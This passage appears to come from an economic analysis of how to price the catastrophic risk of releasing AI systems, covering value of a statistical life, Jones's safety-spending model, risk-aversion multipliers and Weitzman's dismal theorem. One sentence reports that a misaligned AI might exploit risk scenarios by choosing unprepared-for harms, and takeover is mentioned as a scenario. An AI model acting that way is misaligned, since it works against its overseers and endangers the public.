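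Insurers express little confidence about AI. EconoFact, an economics publication, reports that they lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes several that have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. One insurer, Mosaic, said people in the industry see the technology as too much of a "black box." Underwriters ordinarily learn from mistakes because they lose money on policies they price too low. They would lose no money by answering a survey badly, and because catastrophes are rare, they would seldom find out that their answers were wrong.

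I would therefore have underwriters estimate the loss and forecasters with measured track records estimate the intermediate steps. I would not rely on either group alone to estimate how often a catastrophe will happen.

### Events that nobody has imagined

Causal models handle new kinds of attack badly. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase due to AI still gives zero. The analyst has to estimate an absolute number without any record to base it on, which is difficult for an attack someone has thought of and impossible for one nobody has.

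*Dark Speculation* leaves unimagined events out of both estimates it compares, since neither analyst can detect them. Writing more scenarios leaves fewer such events, but nobody can tell how many remain. Carpenter and colleagues note that an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its overseers might respond to the exercise by choosing harms that people have not prepared for, and they suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

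An analyst could roughly estimate how many classes of catastrophe have been missed by using a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams work separately and list 20 and 15 classes of catastrophe, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25 classes. The ecologists' formula gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, so about five are still missing. Teams with similar training would share blind spots, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The method also does not estimate how much the missing catastrophes would cost.

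Broad expert forecasts offer another check because they cover all causes, including those the forecasters can't name. The LEAP panel's forecast for rapid AI progress implies about a 0.2% yearly chance until 2050 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If an analyst's scenarios for events of that size added up to 0.05% a year, the remaining 0.15% would be the panel's implied probability for all other causes, unless the panel was too pessimistic or the scenario estimates were too low. The analyst could publish the price with and without that remainder, since omitting it altogether would give unimagined catastrophes a probability of zero.

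## Putting a value on catastrophic loss

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its cost. For a cyberattack that kills nobody, the cost is mainly repairs and lost business. Other catastrophes would also kill people, and human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Each of these three kinds of loss must be valued differently.

### The value of a statistical life

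Economists price each death avoided using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they calculate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the VSL is $10 million.

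Economists estimate such payments from surveys or from behavior, such as how much extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025.

Studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) use small risks because people's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid large ones. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At the same rate, avoiding even a 1% risk would cost $100,000, which is more than US output per person in a year. The EPA applies the VSL to changes in yearly risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. One AI release would probably fall within that range, since even an added 1 in 25,000 chance of extinction would raise each person's risk by far less than the limit.

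The VSL also ignores whether people die together. A pollutant that kills 340 Americans scattered across the country counts as 340 deaths, or $3.4 billion at a VSL of $10 million. So does a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans at once.

### From a cyberattack to extinction

The table applies a VSL of $10 million to five events in the United States. The deaths and economic losses are illustrative.

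| Event | Deaths | Value of lives lost | Lost output and property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0 | 0 | $1 billion |
| Long power failure | 1,000 | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Epidemic | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $500 billion |
| Death of a tenth of the population | 34 million | $340 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Extinction | 340 million | $3,400 trillion | not added |

Deaths make up most of the total in the last three rows. The economic column should include only what survivors lose, because the VSL already covers the income that the dead would have spent on themselves. After extinction there are no survivors, so adding lost output would count the same loss twice.

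Some catastrophes might kill nobody. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of political power. The value of a statistical life (VSL) cannot measure these losses, and lost output is a poor substitute because an economy that replaced its workers with machines might produce more than before. An analyst would need separate evidence of what people would pay to avoid such outcomes, or would have to leave them out of the price and disclose the omission.

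### Jones's model of safety spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to calculate what share of its income a society should spend on lowering the risk of extinction from AI. Jones uses Covid-19 as a rough benchmark. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

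In his model, people should keep spending on safety until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Here c is consumption, x is safety spending, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at that level of spending, V is the well-being people expect from the rest of their lives, and β discounts it to the present. The left side is the well-being a person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the expected gain from spending that dollar on safety, which slightly lowers the chance of losing V. Jones rearranges the condition into

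s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. He sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. With a VSL of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, v is about 180. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

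The full model allows for diminishing returns to safety spending. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and safety spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across his 10 million simulations with different inputs, the optimal share averaged 8.1%.

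In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. As an approximation, Jones's model gives zero spending if

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

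### A problem with the units

The baseline policy costs more than it is worth at Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 per person at an income of $56,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. Ten years of spending remove more risk than one year does, but they also cost ten times as much, so the number of years, T, should drop out of the test for zero spending. The baseline result is then 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulations would probably also give zero.

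The 1.8% figure needs the same correction. Multiplying $10 million by 1% and by 0.01 gives $1,000 per person for the whole program, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption. Spread over a decade, that is about 0.18% a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States. By contrast, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

Safety spending may still be worthwhile. The baseline assumes that cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point takes a year's GDP. If 1% of that amount were enough, each person would pay less than $1,000 for a benefit worth $25,000. The right amount to spend therefore depends mainly on how much safety spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

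### Why a release needs a different calculation

Even a corrected version of Jones's model would not give a charge for releasing an AI system. If safety research had no effect on the risk, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, but a dangerous release would do just as much harm. For the deaths a release may cause, the charge would be

expected loss of life = added probability of catastrophe × deaths × VSL

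A release that added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would owe $3.4 billion for American lives alone. The calculation requires the release's marginal risk for each size of catastrophe, but not the effectiveness of safety spending. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, but the best research budget would not determine the right tax rate. (In a separate paper in 2024, he asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.)

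### What governments spend on asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's work for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But she questions whether the loss of everyone should be valued as the sum of individual deaths, and compares Jones's figures with actual spending on asteroid defense.

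In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier puts the total US cost of asteroid defense at $3 billion, which is a generous estimate. Her rough guess is that this work halved the yearly risk of an impact that would devastate the United States, from about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,100 American lives on average, at about $0.75 million each. Her benchmark, from Jones, is $7.5 million per life, lower than $10 million because people would be ten years older when the risk arrives.

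Her estimate of lives saved is probably too high. About two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but she counts each such strike on the United States as if it killed the whole population. Leaving those strikes out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below the benchmark.

Low spending on asteroid defense could mean that people care less about extinction than the value of a statistical life (VSL) implies. Chevalier also suggests that the public may struggle to judge small probabilities, and that countries may leave the cost to others. Only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. The low spending is good evidence that governments will underpay for protection the whole world shares, but weak evidence that the VSL is too high for pricing a model's release.

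### The case for prevention without future people

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more prevention, even if only people alive today count. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, they estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

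They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, in their judgment, lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a VSL of $7 million, the calculation is

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk falls by 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion.
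3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The estimate is cautious because it uses a low VSL and a high discount rate. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

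The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of possible worlds and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence. The measures' benefits equal their costs if they lower the risk by about 1 in 1,600, so a skeptic who thinks the total risk is smaller than that would reject the whole package.

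Combining the measures also hides differences between them. Most of the cost is for biosecurity, while AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, the AI work would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 65,000. That is a smaller reduction than the whole package needs, though the case still depends on a probability that nobody can check. The VSL is also better suited to changes this small than to Jones's 1% risk.

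### If future generations count

Jones also tries a version that counts one future generation, as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the value of avoiding extinction. Optimal spending less than doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, because further spending removes less and less risk. The problem with the units affects both percentages. A charge on a release isn't subject to these diminishing returns, so it would triple, from $3.4 billion to $10.2 billion in the one-in-a-million example.

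With a thousand such generations, it would be about $6.8 trillion, or more than a fifth of US GDP. Counting future people also makes extinction much worse than a disaster that kills 99% of humanity. The two are nearly equally bad for people alive today, but survivors of the disaster could rebuild and have descendants.

Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on giving full weight to future generations, because voters would reject the sacrifices it required. Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern for the future instead. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

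That figure is a budget, so pricing a release would require a survey of what people would pay for a given reduction in extinction risk. Their answers may depend on what the survey asks them to consider. In one experiment that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better. An analyst should therefore show any amount for future generations separately from the amount for people alive today.

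### Whose lives a regulator should count

The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) restored the 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Under that guidance, US agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). The 2023 version recommended a global point of view and used a default discount rate of 2% (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion benefit would be about $1.04 trillion.

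The choice of whose lives to count and how to value them can change the price of a global catastrophe by a factor of more than 20. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs $3.4 billion if only American lives count. The global figure is about four times as high if the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in proportion to income, as Chevalier finds it roughly does between Europe and the United States, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all 8 billion lives count at $10 million each, the cost is $80 billion.

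Economists usually defend a lower value of a statistical life in poor countries by arguing that people there would rather keep their money than pay rich-country prices for safety. That argument makes sense when the people protected pay for the protection. It is much weaker for a charge on a developer, because the people at risk would not be paying and may never have agreed to the risk.

A Pigouvian tax should cover harm to everyone, so the global figure is the better basis for a charge. If each country charged only for its own citizens' deaths, a developer would not pay for the full harm unless every country collected its share. But a country that charged for everyone while others charged nothing might drive developers abroad without making the world safer. A regulator acting alone could start with the national figure, publish the global one beside it, and raise the charge as other countries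 adopt charges of their own.

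## Scaling the catastrophe term by risk aversion

The risk premium on a catastrophe depends on risk aversion, γ, and on the share of people's consumption at stake. A formula combines the two into a multiplier on the expected loss.

### The multiplier

Set a person's consumption at 1, and suppose that a catastrophe with a small probability p would destroy a share L of it. Paying a small sum x to remove the risk costs the person x in well-being, because the standard utility function gives one more unit a value of exactly 1 at this level of consumption. The most they would pay is the sum that equals the well-being they expect to save:

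x = p × [u(1) − u(1 − L)] = p × [(1 − L)^(1−γ) − 1] / (γ − 1)

The expected loss is p × L. Dividing x by it gives the number by which to multiply the expected loss:

multiplier = [(1 − L)^(1−γ) − 1] / [(γ − 1) × L]

When γ is 2, this simplifies to 1/(1 − L). If a disaster would cut someone's consumption to a tenth of its level, they would therefore pay ten times the expected loss.

| γ | Loss of 10% | Loss of 50% | Loss of 90% |
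|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 4.67 | 370 |
| 5.35 | 1.34 | 8.9 | 5,718 |

The EPA used 1.24 in its central estimate of the social cost of carbon, and Hambel and colleagues used 5.35 in their rule of thumb. The formula is an approximation that works when the probability is small. For the person with a 1% chance of losing half of $100,000, it gives a payment of $1,000, while the exact equation gives $990.

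For small losses the multiplier is close to 1 + γL/2. A cyberattack that cost the United States $100 billion, or about 0.3% of its output, would have a multiplier of only 1.006 at γ = 4. The multiplier is much larger for near-total losses. Suppose AI brings a 1% chance of losing 10% of consumption, a 0.1% chance of losing 50%, and a 0.01% chance of losing 90%. The 90% loss makes up about 6% of the expected loss, but 30% of what people would pay to avoid these risks at γ = 2, and 90% at γ = 4.

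The multiplier applies only to the consumption that survivors lose. The value of a statistical life (VSL) already reflects what people will pay to reduce a risk, so multiplying the value of lives lost would count their risk aversion twice.

### Sharing the loss

The table assumes that everyone loses the same share of consumption. If a $1 billion loss falls on 20,000 people who each consume $100,000 a year, each loses half a year's consumption, and the multiplier at γ = 4 is 4.67. If 340 million Americans divide the loss equally, each loses about $3 and the multiplier is 1.00006.

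Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published a theorem based on this kind of sharing in 1970. When n people with consumption c each bear an equal part of a loss B, their combined premium is roughly

total premium = p × γ × B² / (2 × n × c)

Doubling the population halves the premium, and in a very large population it almost vanishes. Arrow and Lind concluded that governments should ignore uncertainty when they evaluate public investments. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes them as saying that this result comes from spreading a risk among many people, not from pooling many investments. Unlike Litterman's fire insurer, Arrow and Lind's government divides a single risk into negligible shares.

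*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) sets out the theorem's three main conditions and then criticizes them. The government must take all the project's gains and pay all its losses, then pass them on through taxes. The project's returns must be independent of people's other income. Each person's share must shrink toward zero as the population grows.

An AI catastrophe would break all three conditions. A larger population doesn't reduce each person's exposure to an epidemic. Foldes and Rees make the same point about public goods, whose benefits people do not divide among themselves. A disaster that halved output would also lower everyone's other income and the tax revenue from which a government would pay compensation. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* argues that it was a mistake to apply the theorem to risks that move with the whole economy, although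 governments around the world relied on it for decades.

The theorem may not cover ordinary harm either. The AI-related fraud that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $40,000 per complaint, and nobody spreads those losses over all taxpayers. For a victim who consumes $80,000 a year and absorbs the whole loss in one year, the multiplier is 2 at γ = 2. If the victim can use savings to spread the loss over 20 years, the multiplier falls to about 1.03. Counting fraud at its average dollar loss is therefore reasonable for people with savings or insurance, but understates the harm to those without. The world as a whole cannot borrow, so after a global disaster people could smooth their consumption only by running down surviving stocks and capital.

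### A multiplier for nuclear accidents

Economists have already used a multiplier of this kind to price nuclear accidents. In ExternE, a European research project of the 1990s, they estimated the harm from a severe accident at a French reactor. Schneider (2013) gives the inputs in *Quantification of health and environmental impacts of a nuclear accident*. A reactor's core has a 1 in 100,000 chance of melting each year, and 19% of meltdowns lead to a large release. A release of about 1% of the core costs €17.1 billion. Each reactor generates 7 million megawatt-hours a year, so the expected cost is about half a euro cent per megawatt-hour.

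In *Risk aversion and the external cost of a nuclear accident*, Eeckhoudt, Schieber and Schneider (2000) chose a γ of 2, which multiplied the expected cost by about 20, to 4.6 cents per megawatt-hour. In a 2003 report, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency applied the same factor to the half-cent figure and got about 10 cents. According to Schneider, the multiplier rises from 3.3 at a γ of 1.2 to 19.7 at 2 and 81.7 at 2.5.

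If all of France shared the €17.1 billion cost equally, each of its roughly 60 million people would lose less than €300, and the multiplier would be only slightly above 1. In the formula for a single loss, a multiplier of 19.7 at γ = 2 requires a loss of 95%, so the factor of 20 must come mainly from people who lose almost everything. Bizet and Lévêque (2017), in *Model Uncertainty and the Social Cost of Facing the Nuclear Lottery*, confirm that the method adds up what each individual would pay to avoid their own risk and does not assume that a government spreads the loss.

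Applying the factor to the whole cost may also count some risk aversion twice, because health effects make up about 63% of the €17.1 billion and ExternE had already valued deaths using a monetary value of life. The Nuclear Energy Agency's report (OECD/NEA) calls it "questionable" to apply the theory to collective damage, since the theory describes how one person values a risk to themselves. People may also worry about distant accidents that kill many strangers, and neither γ nor the VSL measures that concern.

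Lee and Kang (2016) later measured γ instead of assuming it. For *Integrated framework for the external cost assessment of nuclear power plant accident*, they surveyed 1,550 people in South Korea about the risk of nuclear accidents. They estimated γ at 1.315 and the multiplier at 5.16, about a quarter of the French figure. In the single-loss formula, this multiplier also corresponds to a loss of about 95%, so the difference in γ roughly accounts for the difference between the two studies' multipliers.

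### Where γ comes from and whose it is

The choice of γ hardly changes the multiplier for a loss of 10%, but for a loss of 90% the highest multiplier in the table is about 1,700 times the lowest. All the values of γ are published or lie between published values.

Economists get high values of γ from stock markets because investors have historically required much higher returns on stocks than on safe bonds, and in standard models it takes a high γ to explain the difference. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg reached 4.3 by matching market returns. The EPA got its much lower figure by fitting interest rates. Eeckhoudt and colleagues picked 2 from a wide range of published estimates, which came mainly from financial risks, according to OECD/NEA. None of these methods involves observing people who face the loss of nearly everything they have.

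In the standard utility function, γ has to represent attitudes to risk, time and inequality all at once. Kousky and colleagues cite a survey by Sælen and others in which these three attitudes were only weakly correlated, and respondents were highly averse to policies that risked substantial losses. In another study they cite, risk aversion grew with the assets at stake and was stronger when damage was irreversible or threatened health or life. These results support a higher γ for catastrophes than for everyday investments, but don't show how much higher.

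We can check a value of γ by working out what it implies for one person. At γ = 4, someone consuming $100,000 a year would pay about $55,000 to avoid a 1% chance of living on $10,000. At γ = 2 they would pay about $8,300, and at γ = 1.24 about $3,000. Few people would give up more than half their consumption to avoid a 1% risk, even one as bad as this. A γ of 4 may describe how investors behave when stocks fall by a third, but it's hard to believe for losses of 90%.

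The γ in a charge should reflect the risk aversion of the people who would bear the loss. A developer's shareholders can diversify, so their attitude to risk has little bearing on the harm to others. The amount that members of the public would pay to avoid a risk also depends on how much they consume. With γ at 2, a person who consumes $100,000 would pay $990 to avoid a 1% chance of losing half of it, while a person who consumes $10,000 would pay $99. Bizet and Lévêque show that a government that minimized the sum of such payments would prefer to put the risk on people who are already worse off. That is a good reason not to use the sum to decide where a danger should fall, but it matters less for a global catastrophe, because nobody can choose its location.

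Kousky and colleagues warn that calculating utility for one average person with a single γ, then multiplying by the population, can produce a very different answer from adding up individual utilities. An average loss of 10% might be a loss of 2% for most people and ruin for some.

The OECD manual notes that the information needed for such calculations can be difficult or expensive to obtain, so practitioners often test how sensitive their results are to the assumptions. For an AI release, they could publish the premium at γ = 1.24, 2 and 4. There is little need to keep arguing over γ if the three premiums are close, but if they differ by a factor of 100, the price depends mostly on the choice of γ.

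### When AI has made the world rich

The multiplier assumes that people would be as rich as they are today when the catastrophe came. Suppose instead that AI had first made them G times richer. A dollar then matters less to them, and the loss, measured against the value of a dollar today, has a multiplier of

adjusted multiplier = multiplier / G^γ

If AI raises consumption tenfold and a disaster then destroys 90% of it, people end up with what they have now. At γ = 2, the multiplier is 10/100, or 0.1. The expected loss in future dollars is large, but people today would pay only a tenth of that amount to avoid the risk. The premium is negative for the same reason that Nordhaus once found a negative premium for climate change.

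| Loss of consumption | Growth at which the premium disappears, γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 1.41 times | 1.47 times |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 4.4 times |

Very little growth is needed to eliminate the premium for a moderate disaster. For a loss of 10%, ordinary growth of 2% a year would eliminate it in under three years. But the usual discount rate already accounts for this effect, because it includes γ times the growth rate. An analyst who discounts future losses at such a rate and also divides by G^γ would count the effect twice.

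Whether an AI disaster would happen when incomes are already high depends on the kind of disaster. A novice could use a chatbot to start an epidemic next year, before AI had raised incomes much. A takeover by systems that outperform people at every task would more likely follow a period of rapid growth. An analyst could give the epidemic the full multiplier and the takeover a smaller one, as long as both calculations use the same growth forecasts as the rest of the price.

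Two considerations limit the negative premium. First, average income could rise tenfold while most of the gain went to the owners of AI companies, so the people who bore the loss might be no richer than today. Second, wealth doesn't protect people against loss of life. The value of a statistical life rises with income, so deaths have a higher dollar cost in a richer world.

### The same γ and the benefits of AI

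A high γ increases the loss from catastrophe and lowers the value of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones showed how strong the second effect can be. In the paper's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Society chooses how long to run AI before shutting it down for good.

Running AI for another year is worth it as long as the growth outweighs the risk:

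10% > 1% × v

Here v is the value of life measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 today, so the gain of 10% exceeds the loss of 6% and society should start. As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar adds less to their well-being while their lives matter to them as much as before. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How fast v rises depends on γ.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total chance of extinction |
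|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

With γ at 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with γ at 2 they would stop accepting the risk after less than five years. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much people consume. On the same assumptions, even unlimited consumption would therefore justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction at γ = 2, and 1 in 13 at γ = 3.

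Jones also considers AI that cures diseases and lengthens lives. In that case γ matters less, because people are trading lives for lives, and they accept much more extinction risk even when γ is high. A regulator that expects medical benefits from a release should therefore value them with the VSL, as it does deaths.

An analyst who applies a γ of 4 to the harm must apply it to the benefits too, rather than treat every dollar of benefit as having the same value. Ignoring this would make little difference for most single releases, because they add so little to anyone's income. It would matter for a system that might multiply output, which is also the kind of system most likely to pose an extreme risk.

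### The dismal theorem

Every calculation so far has used a known loss with a known probability. Weitzman's dismal theorem, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), deals with the case where nobody knows how widely outcomes might vary. The argument has six steps.

1. Consumption today is 1 and future consumption is C. Its growth is Y = ln C, so Y = −1 means that consumption falls to 37% of today's level.
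2. One more unit of future consumption has a value of C^(−γ), which equals e^(−γY). The discounted average of this value over all possible futures is what people would give up today for one certain extra unit later.
3. If Y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the average is finite. Before discounting, it is e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).
4. But people don't know s. They have to estimate it from n past observations, beginning with a belief that favors no particular scale. Mathematically, they give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k).
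5. Averaging over all the values of s that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. The probability of a very bad outcome now shrinks only as a power of its distance from the center, with an exponent of n + k.
6. As Y becomes more negative, e^(−γY) grows exponentially, while its probability shrinks only as a power. Exponential growth eventually wins, so the average is infinite.

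The result holds for every γ above zero. It also holds for any finite amount of data, because more data makes the tail thinner but never thin enough to change the result. Weitzman explains that extreme events are by definition rare, so people cannot learn enough from a limited record to rule them out.

The infinite answer depends entirely on futures in which people have almost nothing. If n + k is 20 and γ is 4, the value of an extra unit of consumption times the probability of that consumption level shrinks until consumption falls to roughly 0.7% of today's level, and grows only below that. Similarly, the enormous number in Newbold and Daigneault's calculation came only from impossible temperatures.

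Weitzman also tried to estimate the probability of extreme warming. He gave equal weight to 22 published studies, which implied about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 7 degrees and a 1% chance of more than 10. He then added the carbon dioxide and methane that soils would release as the world warmed. This feedback raised the 5% threshold from 7 degrees to 11.5 and the 1% threshold from 10 degrees to 22.6. He called his final figures "unbelievably crude," but argued that such uncertainty is a reason to take extreme warming more seriously. AI analysts have no comparable set of studies to average, and a system that helps to build its successor could create a similar feedback.

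### The replies to Weitzman

In a 2011 reply, Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only if, as consumption approaches zero, its probability falls slowly and the value of an extra unit rises without limit. If either assumption fails, the result is finite, and nobody has evidence about either one at near-zero consumption. The modest spending on asteroid defense also suggests that societies won't pay without limit to avoid tiny risks of ruin.

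An infinite willingness to pay is also useless for making choices. AI, biotechnology and any other activity with an unknown chance of total ruin would have an infinite cost, and perhaps so would a decision to ban AI or biotechnology. A regulator couldn't rank two releases that both had an infinite price, even if one were a thousand times more dangerous.

Pindyck replied the same year that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If it is limited, fat tails no longer produce infinite results, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify paying more than a fat-tailed one. Suppose γ is 2 and the worst possible loss is 99% of consumption. Avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss is worth about 1% of consumption, but avoiding a 1 in 20 chance of losing half is worth nearly 5%. An analyst who concentrates on the far tail may therefore overlook the larger part of the risk.

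These replies defeat the infinite answer but not Weitzman's broader point. He also proposed a limit, similar to a value of statistical life but for civilization as a whole, and he expected the results to depend heavily on its size. They do. For a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the exact equation gives these payments as a share of consumption:

| Worst possible loss | γ = 1.24 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
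|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0003% | 0.0009% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 0.0008% | 0.01% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 90% |

At γ = 4, changing the worst loss from 90% to 99.9% raises the payment from almost nothing to nearly all of consumption, although the probability is still one in a million. At γ = 1.24 the same change hardly matters. (The multiplier is no longer accurate in the bottom right of the table. For a loss of 99.9% it would have people pay more than 300 times what they have.)

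The lower rows describe conditions that people could not survive. World output is about $14,000 per person a year, so a 99% loss would leave about 40 cents a day. Even at much smaller losses, the harm would be mainly deaths, and the VSL is the appropriate measure.

The VSL also limits how high γ can be for losses that people survive. With a VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. At γ = 4, someone who consumes $56,000 a year would pay about $19 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of living on a tenth of that for one year. At γ = 2, they would pay about 50 cents. Hardly anyone thinks a year of poverty is worse than death, so a γ of 4 is too high for losses that large.

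A sensible rule is to count a survivor's loss over a year as no worse than a death. For a person with these figures, this caps the payment for a one-in-a-million risk at 0.018% of a year's consumption, whatever the value of γ and however severe the loss. This cap would replace the 21% and 90% in the table. It covers only people alive today. If the price also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent, the cap would rise in proportion to their number and weight, and much of Weitzman's problem would return because people disagree about how to value those generations.

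### Paying to avoid unknown odds

Risk aversion concerns known odds, but nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colored balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when they have no reason to think the unknown mix is worse. Economists call the extra sum people would pay to avoid such uncertainty an ambiguity premium.

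Nuclear power shows how wide the uncertainty can be. *Ambiguity aversion and the expected cost of rare energy disasters* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compares two estimates of the yearly chance of a major accident at one reactor. Engineers' models of how a plant might fail give about 1 in 10 million. The historical record, which includes major accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, gives about 1 in 10,000. The engineers' models can miss human error and events the designers never planned for, such as the 20-meter wave that hit the Fukushima plant, which was built for waves of up to 10 meters. The historical estimate doesn't account for improvements in safety. Bizet and Lévêque add that accidents are not independent repetitions of one event. A single tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima to melt down, and regulators tighten the rules after each disaster.

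To combine such models, Bizet and Lévêque first calculate what a person would pay if each model were true. They then average the results using a second utility function, v, which represents aversion to not knowing which model is right:

payment = W − v⁻¹[Σ μ(m) × v(W − C(m))]

W is the person's wealth, C(m) is what they would pay under model m, and μ(m) is the weight they give that model. The premium for model uncertainty is the difference between the result and what they would pay at the average probability.

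Suppose the 1% chance that the person with $100,000 loses half of it is the average of estimates from two equally credible models, 0.1% and 1.9%. At γ = 2, the person would pay about $100 to remove the risk if the lower estimate were true and about $1,865 if the higher one were.

| Method | Payment |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $500 |
| Risk aversion, using the average probability | $990 |
| Strong aversion to model uncertainty (a coefficient of 10 in v) | $1,022 |
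| Only the worse model counts | $1,865 |

Even strong aversion to model uncertainty adds only about $30 here, because neither payment is a large share of the person's wealth. Counting only the worse model nearly doubles the price. The size of the "ambiguity premium" therefore depends on the rule chosen.

Averaging the probabilities can raise the catastrophe term far more than any premium. In the nuclear case, the average of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the engineers' figure. A risk-neutral analyst who gave both models equal weight would also use this average. Bizet and Lévêque put the social cost of accidents in France at €1.50 per megawatt-hour, while Eeckhoudt and colleagues put it at 4.6 cents. Different damage estimates may explain part of the increase, but the average probability alone is about 26 times the one Eeckhoudt and colleagues used.

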